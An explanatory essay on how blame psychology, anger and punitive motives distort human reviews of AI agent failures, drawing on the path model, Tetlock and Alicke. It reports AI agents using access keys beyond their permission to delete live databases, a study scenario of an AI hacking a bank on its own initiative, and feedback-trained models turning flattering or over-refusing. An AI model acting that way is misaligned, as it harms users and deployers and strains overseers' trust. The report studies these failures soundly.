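# How Punitive Motives and Blame Psychology Distort Human Review of AI Agent Failures

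## What blame is and what a review of an agent failure must decide

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as browsers, code and accounts. When an agent destroys data, sends a false report or spends money wrongly, people must work out what happened, who is at fault and what to change. Psychologists have studied such judgments about human conduct for decades, and about machines more recently. Their work is relevant because people review an agent's failure as they would a careless colleague's or a reckless driver's, by looking for someone who meant harm or should have known better. This habit can help or mislead reviewers, depending on the purpose of the review.

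Definitions of an AI agent differ between fields. For its survey of 30 widely used products, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) required four properties: autonomy, the ability to pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into steps, the ability to change things through tools, and enough generality to handle loosely specified tasks. The ability to change things matters most for blame, because an agent can do harm directly, while a chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on its output.

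In an invented case, an engineer at a small hotel-booking firm asks a coding agent to tidy a test environment, a copy of the firm's system on which staff try out changes. When its login fails, the agent searches the project's files, finds an access key that the firm created for another purpose, and uses it to delete a storage volume that the agent had labeled as test data in its working notes. The volume holds the live bookings, and the newest backup is three months old. Hotels turn guests away for two days. The engineer is the user, who gave the agent its task. The booking firm is the deployer, which put the agent into service, and the AI company that built the agent is the developer.

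Real events have come close to this. Techzine reported that an agent working in a test environment at the software company PocketOS ran into a credentials problem and used a token that was meant for a limited function but granted broad permissions. The agent deleted the company's production database and backups, causing a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD incident monitor entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A year earlier, an agent from the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, wiping out data for more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of agent-related events and classed 92 as safety failures with no attacker; 87 of those did real harm. The registry is a selection of public disclosures,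 so it cannot show how often agents fail.

### Cause, blame, punishment and liability

The agent's command and the access the key allowed both caused the loss of the bookings, and the old backup helped make the loss last. These causes alone don't establish that anyone was at fault, since a flood in the server room could have caused the same loss.

Blame is a moral judgment that someone is at fault for a bad event. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) distinguish it from anger and from judgments of wrongness. People can be angry at the weather, and they can judge an act wrong, such as deleting data without checking. Blame is directed at a party, and the person blaming is expected to have grounds, which they call warrant. People can get away with calling something wrong when they can't explain why, but it is less acceptable to say that an engineer deserves blame without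 having a reason.

Punishment imposes a cost on someone for what they did, and it can occur without blame, just as blame can occur without punishment. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe point out in an earlier chapter, *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, that a creature with no grasp of other minds might still punish, though it could not blame as humans do. A manager can hold the engineer at fault and do no more than talk to them about it. Punishment is harder to identify when it involves the agent, because switching it off looks the same whether it is meant as a punishment or a precaution.

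Liability is a legal duty to pay for or answer for harm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI system is not a legal person under current American tort law (the law of civil wrongs), so it cannot be a defendant or compensate anyone. Liability can also be far out of proportion to fault. In the paper's example, a victim has lost $100,000, and a jury assigns 1% of the fault to the victim, 1% to one defendant and 98% to another. Under joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole award from any defendant at fault, the victim may demand $99,000 from the defendant who is 1% at fault. Under a different rule, contributory negligence, the victim's own 1% would rule out any payment. The paper uses "blame" and "fault" interchangeably for what jurors find. A manager's moral judgment of the engineer is separate from a jury's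 finding and need not involve a court.

### Three questions a review can ask

A review of the booking failure could try to establish what caused the loss, what would prevent another, or who should be held accountable for it. These questions need different evidence, and a fact that matters a great deal to one may be irrelevant to another, but people tend to treat them as a single inquiry.

| Fact about the case | What caused the loss? | What would prevent the next one? | Who should answer for it? |
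|---|---|---|---|
| The key opened live data as well as test data | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant if someone had a duty to narrow it |
| The hosting company could hold every deletion for a day | Marginal | Relevant | Irrelevant unless the company owed its customers such a delay |
| Hotels lost two days of trade | Irrelevant | Relevant to how much to spend | Relevant to compensation, disputed for blame |
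| The booking firm is rich | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant to fault, relevant to whether victims get paid |
| The engineer is rude to colleagues | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

Nobody in the story would think of blaming the hosting company, yet having it hold deletions for one day might be the cheapest remedy. A review that considers only what the blameworthy parties could change will miss it.

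Distortion is a shift in a judgment caused by something irrelevant to the question the review should answer. Reviewers can reasonably recommend more frequent backups because of the two lost days, since the size of a loss affects how much prevention is worth. But if the same loss leads them to conclude that the engineer could easily have foreseen the deletion, their judgment is distorted, because the loss came afterwards and has no bearing on what anyone could have foreseen.

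Malle and colleagues object to this kind of language. The psychologist Mark Alicke had divided the information people use into evidence that should influence blame and extras that should not. Malle and colleagues reply that the experts who would have to draw this line disagree. A utilitarian, for example, judges acts by their consequences, so the size of the loss is what counts. Voiklis and Malle, in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, add that laboratory studies rarely have an objective criterion for a correct moral judgment. They propose using the community's standard, by which bias means blaming more or less than the community accepts. That may work for a driver who runs a red light, but it helps less with AI agents, because people have had little time to form shared expectations about how much blame a deletion deserves.

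Defining distortion relative to a stated question answers part of the objection. Investigators can test claims about causes and remedies, for example by rerunning the booking task with a narrower key and seeing whether the live data survive. They have no such test for who should answer for the failure. The claim that some factor distorted that judgment is therefore weaker, and whoever makes it must explain why the factor should not count.

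### The path model of blame

Malle and colleagues propose the path model to explain how people arrive at blame. They use "agent" to mean any person or group that acts, but this section uses "party" to avoid confusion with AI agents.

The process begins when an observer notices an event that violates a norm. The observer then asks whether some party caused it. If none did, the observer may feel angry or sad but has nobody to blame. If one did, the observer asks whether that party caused it intentionally. For an intentional act, the observer weighs the party's reasons. Self-defense can reduce blame to a minimum, while a selfish or vengeful motive increases it. For an unintentional event, the observer asks whether the party should have prevented it (obligation) and whether the party could have (capacity). Capacity covers both foreseeing the harm and being able to stop it. The observer blames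 the party for an unintentional event only if the observer finds or assumes both obligation and capacity.

People follow this order by default but skip steps whose answers they already have. When they hear of a school shooting, for example, they know at once that the shooter caused the harm, intended it and had no justification.

The psychologists' own experiments support the sequence. In one, participants read about norm violations and could ask for more information. They asked mostly about causes when they knew only that something bad had happened, about intention once they knew that a party had caused it, and about reasons once they knew that the act was intentional. Unintentional events often prompted questions about prevention, but also questions about background and other people's involvement, which fit the model less well. When the experimenters instead offered pieces of information,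 participants showed the predicted preferences even with only two seconds to accept or refuse. There is less evidence on obligation, because most studies describe parties who plainly had a duty to prevent the harm. Alicke and others argue for the opposite order, in which people blame first and find reasons afterward, while Nguyen and colleagues report that the model's factors reliably predicted how mock jurors ranked the parties' fault in AI cases.

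We can apply these steps to the booking case, starting with the AI agent. Deleting a firm's live records violates a norm, and the agent's command deleted them. For Malle and colleagues, an intentional act, as ordinary people understand it, requires desire, belief, intention, skill and awareness. The agent chose the delete command, but its notes label the volume as test data, so the loss of live bookings appears unintentional. The agent seems to have had an obligation to prevent the loss, because its instruction confined it to the test environment, and the capacity to do so, because a single query would have shown what the volume held. On those answers the agent deserves substantial blame, if it is the kind of thing one can blame. Malle and colleagues require a party that can understand and remember norms and adjust its behavior to them, which rules out a one-year-old but not a five-year-old.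 Whether an AI agent meets this requirement is open to dispute, so two reviewers who agree on every fact in the log could still disagree about whether the agent can be blamed.

The engineer contributed to the event by setting the task, and clearly did not intend the loss. Blame then depends on whether a user has a duty to watch an agent at work, and on whether this user could have stopped a deletion that took seconds. If the firm had told staff to approve each destructive command and the engineer had switched the prompts off, the engineer would have had both the duty and the capacity to prevent the loss. If the agent never asked for approval, the engineer had almost no capacity to prevent it and should receive almost no blame.

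The developer's causal link to the failure is more remote. Malle and colleagues discuss vicarious blame, as when people blame pet owners for their dogs, parents for their children and managers for accidents at work. People accept causation by neglect in such cases, reasoning that the dog would not have bitten the child if the owner had used a leash. The developer's equivalent of a leash might be a built-in refusal to run a destructive command without confirmation. But obligation has limits. Parents need not prevent what their grown-up children do at work, and a developer could argue that it likewise need not prevent what happens when a customer gives an agent a key to everything. That argument shifts attention to the booking firm, which made the key and left it in a file. The verdict on both companies depends heavily on obligation, the step with the least direct evidence.

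Suppose instead that the agent's notes identify the volume as live and the agent deletes it anyway to finish the job. An observer who calls this intentional would then ask about the agent's reasons. In the model, observers ask what could have prevented an event only if they judge it unintentional. So a reviewer who decides early on that the agent "chose" to delete the data would have less reason to ask about the key, even though narrowing the key's permissions would have saved the bookings either way.

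### Incident reviews, human feedback and the evidence about both

An incident review is an organized inquiry into the causes of a failure and its remedies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) takes its approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the immediate error back through supervision to the habits of the organization. It sorts the causes of agent failures into system factors, such as training and the scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools); contextual factors, such as the task and the agent's access; and cognitive errors, such as misreading a request. The booking case has all three: scaffolding with no confirmation step, a key with excessive access, and a mislabeled volume. To find such causes, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools, which they may have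 to request from the developer or deployer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) names prevention as the main goal of incident analysis but finds no consensus on what incident reports are for. Some reporting schemes gather enough detail for causal analysis, while others mainly flag cases for later investigation. The reporting duty in the European Union's AI Act applies mainly to harm that has occurred and leaves out near misses. A delete command that failed by luck would not have to be reported, though investigators could learn as much about prevention from it as from one that succeeded.

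Human feedback consists of people's ratings, comparisons or corrections of an AI system's behavior. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer, then train the first model to produce more of what the second scores highly. With an agent, people may compare whole records of actions. A rater who gives the booking record one point out of five may be objecting to the borrowed key, the missing check or the stranded guests. The score is the same in each case, so training will discourage whatever behavior low scores happen to go with. Ezell and colleagues describe known side effects of human feedback. Users who reward agreeable answers over correct ones encourage flattery, and rewarding a model for turning down malicious requests can make it refuse too often. In April 2025 an update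 to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model overly flattering, and the company suspected a combination of changes, including one meant to make better use of user feedback.

Most studies of blame, including most of those about AI, ask lay people, not incident reviewers or professional raters, to read a short written scenario and fill in rating scales. In a typical example, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read that a user had told an AI system to generate money and that the system had done so by hacking bank accounts. They then rated both parties on causality, blame and foreseeability, and judged the AI more severely than the user throughout. A reviewer at the booking firm, by contrast, would have days or weeks to read logs and question colleagues.

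Malle and colleagues also argue that readers who must judge a stranger from a few ambiguous lines in a written scenario will search every detail for clues. What looks like prejudice may therefore be a sensible guess from poor information. If so, some of the effects would shrink if reviewers had a full log. Professional experience may matter too. Voiklis and Malle cite a 1991 experiment in which circuit judges adjusted their blame in response to mitigating information twice as much as students did.

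## How the wish to enforce norms changes judgments of responsibility

In the path model, an observer starts from a bad event and works toward a judgment of blame, but some observers want somebody punished before they know the facts. A reviewer at the booking firm might have spent a year reading about agents that deleted other companies' data, and come away feeling that nobody is ever punished for it. Philip Tetlock's theory of the intuitive prosecutor predicts how the goal of enforcing norms would affect this reviewer. Mark Alicke's theory of blame validation predicts how an early emotional reaction would affect the reviewer's interpretation of the evidence. Malle and others doubt that either effect is as large or as general as its proponents think.

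### The intuitive prosecutor

In Tetlock's (2002) terms, an intuitive prosecutor judges in order to uphold norms by detecting and punishing those who break them (a social-control goal). An intuitive scientist instead wants to understand why something happened. The same person can be either, depending on the circumstances.

Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) propose in *Rage and reason* that people adopt the prosecutor's mindset when they see someone seriously violate a norm and also believe that the violator got away with it. They then become slower to accept that circumstances explain someone's conduct, and quicker to infer bad character or intent and to recommend harsh punishment. In the booking case, a reviewer with this mindset would give less weight to the key's excessive permissions and the mistaken label, and would need less evidence to call the engineer reckless. Punishing the violator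 ends the mindset. The person may still be angry, but the theory predicts that the anger will no longer affect how they judge others.

Ask and Pina (2011), in *On Being Angry and Punitive*, summarize Tetlock's argument that the mindset can be useful because enforcing rules is a basic problem for human groups, even if a strong urge to punish sometimes leads people to punish indiscriminately. Goldberg and colleagues add that people who think others are getting away with breaking the rules see little need to search carefully for each offender's excuses. That belief might be a reason for a strict general policy, but it provides no evidence about whether a particular engineer was careless, so it would still distort a review meant to find out.

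### An unpunished assault and four unrelated accidents

Goldberg and colleagues tested the theory on 133 undergraduates, who believed they were taking part in two separate studies. In the first part, most of them watched a scene from the film *My Bodyguard* in which a man beats up a helpless teenager. Beforehand, the experimenters told one group that the man was caught and appropriately punished, and another that he was caught but escaped punishment on a technicality. A third group was not told what happened to him, and a fourth saw no film. The viewers then rated how strongly they felt each of 17 emotions.

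In the supposed second study, the students read four short stories about carelessness or recklessness. A parking attendant leaves a car with a faulty brake at the top of a hill, and it rolls into someone on a motor scooter. A construction worker goes home without checking the boards over a sidewalk, and a pedestrian breaks an ankle and a collarbone. A foreman ignores a badly attached safety guard until the end of the day, and a worker loses two fingers. A car salesman sells a car with a hidden defect, which costs the buyer $1,000. Some stories include possible excuses. For example, the attendant's employer had given him no guidelines for cars with faulty brakes, and the construction company had stopped paying overtime. The students rated how intentional and reckless each person's conduct was, how likely the person was to be reckless in the future, how much blame and punishment the person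 deserved, and how much money the victim should receive. The researchers averaged these ratings into a punitiveness score.

The film made all three groups of viewers about equally angry. Their average anger was 4.18 on an eight-point scale, compared with 1.56 among students who saw no film. The groups differed in how closely students' anger tracked their judgments of the four strangers.

| What students learned about the attacker | Students | Share of variation in punitiveness that anger accounted for (R²) | Link between judged intention and punishment | Same link after allowing for anger |
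|---|---|---|---|---|
| He was punished | 27 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| He escaped punishment | 29 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.26, not significant |
| Nothing about his fate | 50 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| No film | 27 | 0.00 | Not reported | Not reported |

Among students who believed the attacker had escaped punishment, the angrier ones were much harsher toward people who had nothing to do with him. Anger barely predicted harshness in the other groups. Students who did not know the attacker's fate resembled those who knew he had been punished. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that people may need an explicit justification, such as knowing that a crime went unpunished, before anger leads them to punish more harshly.

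People usually recommend more punishment for an act they consider more intentional, and students in all three film groups did so. When the analysis controlled for anger, the link between perceived intention and punishment remained statistically significant in two groups but not among students who thought the attacker had escaped. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that anger had replaced intention as the basis for these students' punishments.

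The groups were too small to support that conclusion firmly. The remaining link between intention and punishment was 0.26 in the group that thought the attacker had escaped and 0.37 in the group that knew nothing of his fate. The second figure was statistically significant with 50 students, but a link of the same strength is harder to distinguish from zero in a group of 29. The students who thought the attacker had escaped may therefore have paid somewhat less attention to intention without ignoring it. The estimate of 0.51 for anger is also imprecise, because it comes from only 27 students. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.7, though even the bottom of that range is well above the figures for the other groups.

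The experiment showed a closer link between anger and punitiveness among students who thought the attacker had escaped punishment, but it did not show that these students were harsher on average. Eight of them felt little anger at the assault and tended to be lenient when judging the four stories. Goldberg and colleagues speculate that these eight may have trusted the legal system enough to assume the court had a good reason for letting the attacker off. If so, hearing about an unpunished offense makes people more punitive only if they think the lack of punishment is unjust.

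### How anger changes judgments of intent

Ask and Pina also object that Goldberg and colleagues relied on natural differences in how angry the film made people. The experimenters assigned the attacker's fate at random but could not assign each viewer's anger, and people who anger easily may also punish readily. That tendency alone wouldn't explain why anger mattered in only one group, but it makes the size of the effect hard to interpret.

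Ask and Pina therefore induced anger in some of the 143 students at a Swedish university who took part in their study. Each student imagined being the main character in one of three stories: a worker whose employer treats her unfairly and takes credit for her efforts, a woman whose grandfather has died of cancer, or someone having an ordinary day. They all then read about Jakob, the treasurer of a sports club, who had withdrawn money for renovations and failed to return the roughly $1,000 left over. Jakob said he had forgotten.

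The angry students thought Jakob's behavior was more intentional than the students in a neutral mood did. They also thought he had more control over what happened and wanted him punished more severely. Sad students did not differ from neutral ones, so a bad mood in general was not enough to change these judgments. The effects were modest. The emotion conditions accounted for about 5% of the variation in judged intent, 4% in judged control and 8% in punitiveness. The analysis suggested that anger made students more punitive mainly by making Jakob's behavior seem more intentional.

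Goldberg and colleagues' angriest students seemed to punish without much regard to intention, whereas Ask and Pina's saw more intention and punished accordingly. The first pattern would be easier to catch in a review. If a reviewer finds that the engineer made an honest mistake but recommends dismissal, a reader can see that the recommendation doesn't follow. But if anger has already led the reviewer to find that the engineer knew the risk, the same recommendation will look consistent, and the reader would have to check the logs to discover the problem.

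Ask and Pina's experiment could not test whether punishment ends the mindset, because the unfair employer seems to face no consequences in any version of the story.

### Later tests of the theory

Tetlock and colleagues tested the theory again in 2007 with North American participants. *Desiring to punish leaders* (Singh and Rai, 2021) reports that people in these and earlier experiments judged more harshly when a previous punishment had been inadequate. The 2007 study combined participants' explanations of the offense, their outrage and their wish to punish into one score because the three were correlated. This score can show that people became more prosecutorial overall, but not whether they first decided that the offender was a bad person or first wanted to punish and then thought worse of the offender.

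*From Wrongdoing to Imprisonment* (Singh, Simons and colleagues, 2012) tries to separate the reactions that come between learning of a wrong and wanting punishment: an explanation of its cause, anger, blame, and the goals of retribution and deterrence. Retribution means making the offender atone for the harm done, and deterrence means preventing future harm in society. An incident reviewer who wants to "send a message" to AI companies is pursuing deterrence, which can look much like the ordinary aim of preventing another failure. But dismissing the engineer might deter other engineers and still leave the same key in the same file, when narrowing the key's permissions would prevent a repeat without deterring anyone.

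In Singh and Rai's first experiment, 168 management students in India read about a national politician accused of serious financial misappropriation. In one version he resigned at once, in another after six months of pressure, and in the third he stayed in office. On a nine-point scale, the students' wish to punish him averaged 5.85 after an immediate resignation, 6.05 after a late one and 7.19 when he stayed. They were also angrier with the politician who stayed and thought him more likely to do the same thing again.

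The paper presents this as evidence that resignation, as a form of punishment, switches off the prosecutor's mindset. A simpler explanation is that clinging to office can seem like a second offense, and people may infer something about a politician's character from it. A politician who has resigned has also already received part of the punishment, so there is less left to demand. The students in this study judged the same man whose response to the scandal they had read about, whereas Goldberg and colleagues' students carried their anger over to strangers. Goldberg and colleagues' older experiment is therefore the closer comparison for a reviewer influenced by earlier agent failures at other companies.

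### Blame validation

In Tetlock's theory, the wish to blame comes from something that happened before the case under review, but a reviewer can also form it within moments of hearing about the case itself. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, argues that people react emotionally to harmful events and to those involved, and that these reactions push them toward blaming whoever makes them feel worst. In what he calls blame validation, they interpret the evidence about how much control that person had over the act, its effects and the outcome in a way that supports the blame they already want to assign.

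Blame validation can work in three ways, one of which is by lowering the standard of proof people require. In a 1991 study by Kassin and Garfield, which Alicke describes, participants read a murder trial transcript. Those who then watched video of the crime scene set a lower standard for conviction than those who saw footage of a different murder or none at all.

People may also see the same evidence as a stronger case against someone after a bad outcome. Alicke and colleagues asked participants about a psychiatrist who had to decide whether to release a patient from a hospital. Some participants learned that the decision turned out well and others that it turned out badly. All then rated whether various facts about the case, such as the patient's past conviction for assaulting a man in a bar, had supported the decision. Those who learned of a bad outcome tended to say that such facts favored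 the option the psychiatrist had rejected.

Finally, people may look for evidence selectively. Mazzocco and Alicke (1999) described a subway passenger who felt threatened by four teenagers asking for money and shot one of them dead. Some participants learned that the teenagers were gang members, and others that they were star athletes collecting for their football team. Everyone could then choose to read three of four witness statements, two for the prosecution and two for the defense. Three-quarters of those told about athletes preferred more prosecution testimony, compared with 40% of those told about gang members. This bias could be especially damaging after an agent failure, because a reviewer has to decide which logs, settings and messages to request. A reviewer who already suspects the engineer might request the engineer's chat history but never ask who created the key.

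Alicke expects these effects to be strongest when the evidence is weak or ambiguous. Clear evidence that someone meant no harm or had little influence on the outcome should reduce them. People who know they are prone to a bias can also try to correct for it, though he warns that they may form new negative impressions while guarding against the old one. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor note in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?* (2018) that the theory deals mainly with offenses already known to have occurred. The booking case fits that description, since nobody doubts that the data are gone and the dispute is over who is to blame.

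### The speeding driver

Alicke's best-known experiment on this subject, reported in *Culpable Causation* (1992), tested judgments of causation, which might seem less open to emotion than judgments of blame. In the experiment, 174 students read about John, who was driving at about 40 miles per hour in a 30-mile-per-hour zone when he hit another car and injured its driver. Half the students read that John was hurrying home to keep his parents from seeing an anniversary present, and half read that he was hurrying to keep them from seeing a vial of cocaine. Each story also included one other contributing cause: oil on the road, a tree branch covering a stop sign, or another driver who ignored a stop sign.

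When asked for the primary cause of the accident, 69 of 87 students named John if he was hiding cocaine, compared with 43 of 87 if he was hiding a gift. The motive affected answers even when the other driver had run a stop sign, with 17 of 29 students naming John in the cocaine version and 8 of 29 in the gift version. John's speed and everything that happened on the road were the same in each pair of stories.

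The effect was smaller when students rated from 0 to 10 how far John was a cause of the accident, with averages of 6.50 for the cocaine version and 5.70 for the gift version. His motive made little difference to how much money students would award the injured driver, which averaged roughly $22,900 and $20,600 respectively. They awarded far less when the injured driver had run the stop sign. The bad motive therefore mattered most when students had to pick a single culprit or condition, as many incident forms require reviewers to do in a box marked "root cause."

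Alicke draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg to explain why people might answer this way. Feinberg observed that people pick out one cause among many for different purposes: to explain what made this occasion different from others, to find something they can change to get a different result, or to put a "stain" on the person most at fault. These purposes correspond closely to the three questions a reviewer can ask. A reviewer who writes "the engineer's carelessness" under "root cause" may have answered the question about fault, while everyone else reads the answer as an explanation or a suggested remedy.

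A second experiment in the same article bears more directly on remedies. In it, 290 students read a story about Robert, who missed a concert after four delays. One delay was his own fault, such as a police stop for driving at 60 in a 25-mile-per-hour zone, and the other three were not. When students listed ways he could have arrived on time, they cited the blameworthy event most often, even though avoiding any one of the delays would have saved the same amount of time. This may have been sensible advice, because Robert could control his speed but not whether a police officer mistook his car for a stolen one. Unlike Robert, a firm reviewing its own system can also change the parts for which nobody was at fault.

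Researchers also disagree about why John's motive mattered. *Causal Superseding*, a study of how one person's conduct affects judgments of another's causal role, describes a rival explanation. It cites work suggesting that people give more causal weight to abnormal acts, meaning acts that break a moral rule or are merely unusual. Hiding cocaine is both wrong and unusual, so the driving experiment can't separate the two explanations. If abnormality explains the effect, people could single out an agent's strange but harmless behavior as a cause without being angry or wanting to punish anyone.

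### Evidence that people follow the facts

Malle and his collaborators offer a different account of how people use information, in which social life constrains blame. They distinguish reaching a judgment privately from expressing it publicly, and they hold that goals, roles and norms guide its expression. People who blame someone publicly may have to defend what they say. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, adds that blame and punishment harm their targets and can provoke retaliation. Kupfer suggests that these effects may explain why people pay more attention to intent when they blame than when they praise.

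If people expect to defend their blame, they should change it when the facts change. Monroe and Malle tested this in *People Systematically Update Moral Judgments of Blame* (2019). Participants judged someone who had violated a norm, received new information about causes or mental states, and judged again. They lowered their blame in response to excusing facts about as readily as they raised it in response to aggravating ones. Under blame validation, people should hold on to their first judgment and discount the excuses.

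Clark and colleagues argued in 2014 that the wish to punish strengthens people's belief in free will, since punishment seems fair only if offenders could have acted otherwise. In their experiments, people who had just learned of an immoral act expressed a stronger belief that humans have free will. Monroe and Ysidron (2021) ran three replications and found no consistent effect. Participants did credit an immoral person with more free will than someone who had done nothing unusual, but they did the same for people who behaved in surprisingly good or strange ways. This suggests that broken expectations, rather than a wish to punish, caused the difference. Clark, Winegard and Shariff replied in the same year with new experiments and pooled analyses that supported the original theory, although the effect on general belief in free will was small. The replications weaken the case for a change in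 general belief, but they leave open whether anger changes how people judge a particular offender's intentions.

Some experiments are much more informative than others on that narrower question. Readers may reasonably suspect that someone hurrying to hide cocaine, as John was, was a more reckless or distracted driver. An information-based theory can explain that, but it has more trouble explaining Ask and Pina's result, because a story about an unfair employer contains no information about whether Jakob meant to keep the club's money. The film about the escaped attacker likewise contains no information about a parking attendant. Goldberg and colleagues considered whether their students had concluded that the world was unjust and deliberately adjusted their punishments, but rejected this because no student reported seeing a connection between the film and the stories. That isn't conclusive,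 since people don't always know what has influenced them, but a deliberate policy also wouldn't explain why harshness depended so heavily on each student's anger.

The two accounts are compatible to a degree. Monroe and Malle studied how people revise a judgment when given a relevant fact. Anger could make their initial judgment harsher, or affect which facts they ask for, even if they respond properly to each fact they receive. *Punitive but discerning*, another series of experiments, draws a similar distinction for a different motive. Concern for reputation can increase punishment when it is unclear whether someone deserves it, without making people less sensitive to nuance. In an incident review, this would make the collection of evidence more vulnerable to distortion than its interpretation. A reviewer might immediately revise their judgment on seeing that the agent had mislabeled the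 volume, but never open the agent's notes.

### A prediction for agent failures

Tetlock's theory predicts that the reviewer who has been following other companies' failures will judge the booking failure more harshly if the reviewer is angry about those failures and believes that nobody faced any consequences. A colleague who is equally angry, but knows that the earlier companies compensated their customers and dismissed those responsible, should judge it no more harshly than anyone else. The same should be true of a colleague who has heard nothing about what followed, if the 50 students who never learned the attacker's fate are a guide.

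The theory is less clear about who would receive the extra blame. In the film experiment, anger at a violent man affected judgments of a careless foreman and a dishonest salesman, so people angry at AI companies might well blame the booking firm's engineer more. They could also blame the agent more, if people want to punish machines at all.

Harsher judgment is sometimes justified. If the same developer's agent had already deleted live data at three other firms, the developer should have seen the danger, and a reviewer would be right to hold it to a higher standard. A test for distortion should therefore use an earlier failure at an unrelated company, involving a different kind of AI product. The experimenters would tell some participants that those responsible had faced consequences, others that they had not, and a third group nothing. All three groups would then judge the booking case and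 choose which records to examine.

None of the experiments described in this section tested professional reviewers judging failures by AI agents. Goldberg and colleagues came closest, but their participants were students, not investigators or engineers, and they judged only humans. Fuller records and experience might weaken the effect in professional reviewers. But these reviewers also hear about far more failures than the public does, including many for which nobody was held accountable, and this could strengthen it.

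## How signs of control and intention raise blame

Details of the booking case can raise blame, as can anger that a reviewer brings from elsewhere. The agent picked one command out of several it could have run. The engineer may have had a stop button, or approval prompts to switch on. Each of these is a controllability cue, a sign that someone could have acted otherwise or prevented the harm. Control is a better reason for blame than anger at strangers, and the path model includes it as "capacity". But people also respond to these cues when the agent or person had little real control.

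### Three kinds of control

Alicke defines personal control as a person's freedom to bring about the acts and outcomes they want, or to avoid those they don't. He analyzes it through the links between what the person had in mind, what they did, and what happened as a result.

Volitional behavior control connects the mind to the act. It is high when a person acts freely and on purpose, and low when they act by accident or are forced to act. If the booking agent could have stopped and asked the engineer for a new login, its use of the wrong key looks more freely chosen than if its instructions ruled out stopping.

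Causal control connects the act to the harm, and depends on how much the act contributed. The delete command would have had less causal control if the storage volume had been failing and would have lost the bookings that night anyway.

Volitional outcome control is the link between a person's mind and the harm. It depends on whether the person wanted the result and whether it came about as they expected. The agent had labeled the volume as test data in its notes, so it had little control of this kind over the loss of live bookings. It would have had much more if it had labeled the volume as live and deleted it anyway.

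Alicke treats all three as matters of degree. A person's capacities or situation can limit their control. Someone having an epileptic seizure has almost no control over their movements, whereas a dieter can still refuse dessert. AI agents have rough equivalents of both limits. During a long task, an early warning may drop out of the text the model can process at once, which is a limit of capacity. A permission setting that stops the agent from looking inside a volume before deleting it is a situational limit.

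In the psychologist Bernard Weiner's 1995 theory, as Alicke summarizes it, observers first ask whether a person or something impersonal caused the event, then how far the person controlled the harmful outcome, and then whether there were mitigating circumstances. Suppose an agent pays a supplier twice. If a network fault repeated the payment, the cause is impersonal and the inquiry into responsibility ends there. If the agent skipped a check that it had the tools to run, the outcome was controllable. A user's instruction to skip checks to save time would be a mitigating circumstance.

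In Weiner's sequence, observers judge how much control someone had before holding that person responsible, but under blame validation, observers who already want to blame someone exaggerate that person's control. Measuring control and blame in a questionnaire can't show which judgment came first, so the most informative experiments vary how much control a person has in a story and measure the effect on blame.

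### An AI system that hacks a bank

María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado did this in the five experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Participants recruited online in Britain and the United States read about Henry Brown, a user of a popular AI system, and the theft of millions of dollars from accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank. They rated from 0 to 100 to what extent each party caused the theft, deserved blame for it and could have foreseen it.

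| What happened in the story | Blame for Henry | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Experiment 1:* Henry asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 45 | 78 | |
| *Experiment 2:* Henry orders the AI to hack | 87 | 47 | |
| Henry asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | |
| The AI sets its own goal and decides to hack | 49 | 73 | |
| *Experiment 3:* The AI orders Henry to hack | 87 | 57 | |
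| The AI asks for money and Henry decides to hack | 94 | 26 | |
| *Experiment 4:* Henry orders the AI to hack, and the developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Henry asks for money, the AI decides to hack, and the developer had not tested enough | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| *Experiment 5:* Henry orders the AI to hack | 93 | 48 for the language model, 50 for the acting component | |
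| Henry asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 28 | 70 for the language model, 79 for the acting component | |

When participants in the first experiment explained their ratings, they mentioned intent or foresight most often (26% of responses), followed by autonomy (20%) and broken norms (18%).

The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. When Henry ordered the hacking, most of the blame moved to him, even though the AI broke into the same bank. Participants also rated the AI as less of a cause when it followed an order (62) than when it chose the method (80). In Alicke's terms, the AI was just as close to the harm in both stories but had less control over its own behavior when following an order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the obedient AI as lacking autonomy. They contrast this with earlier research on two humans, in which people generally treated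 the one who carried out the order as the actual cause.

The reversal is harder to interpret because, of the stories in this experiment, only the one in which Henry orders the hacking calls him "a malicious user." Some of his 87 points may come from that label.

Participants did not blame the AI measurably more or less when it chose the goal as well as the method. In that version, Henry only told the AI about his hopes for a political campaign, and the AI concluded that money would increase its influence. Each version had only slightly more than 50 participants, so the study could have missed a difference of about ten points. Henry still received an average of 49 points of blame, which is odd because he had asked for nothing. The standard deviation was 35, so many participants must have blamed him much more or much less than that.

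Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. Henry received 87 points for obeying an order to hack, the same as for giving one, whereas the AI received 47 for obeying. Participants seem to have assumed that Henry could refuse and the AI could not. When the AI only asked for money and Henry thought of hacking, he received almost all the blame. The comparison is between two separate experiments, whose participants averaged about 38 and 45 years old, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

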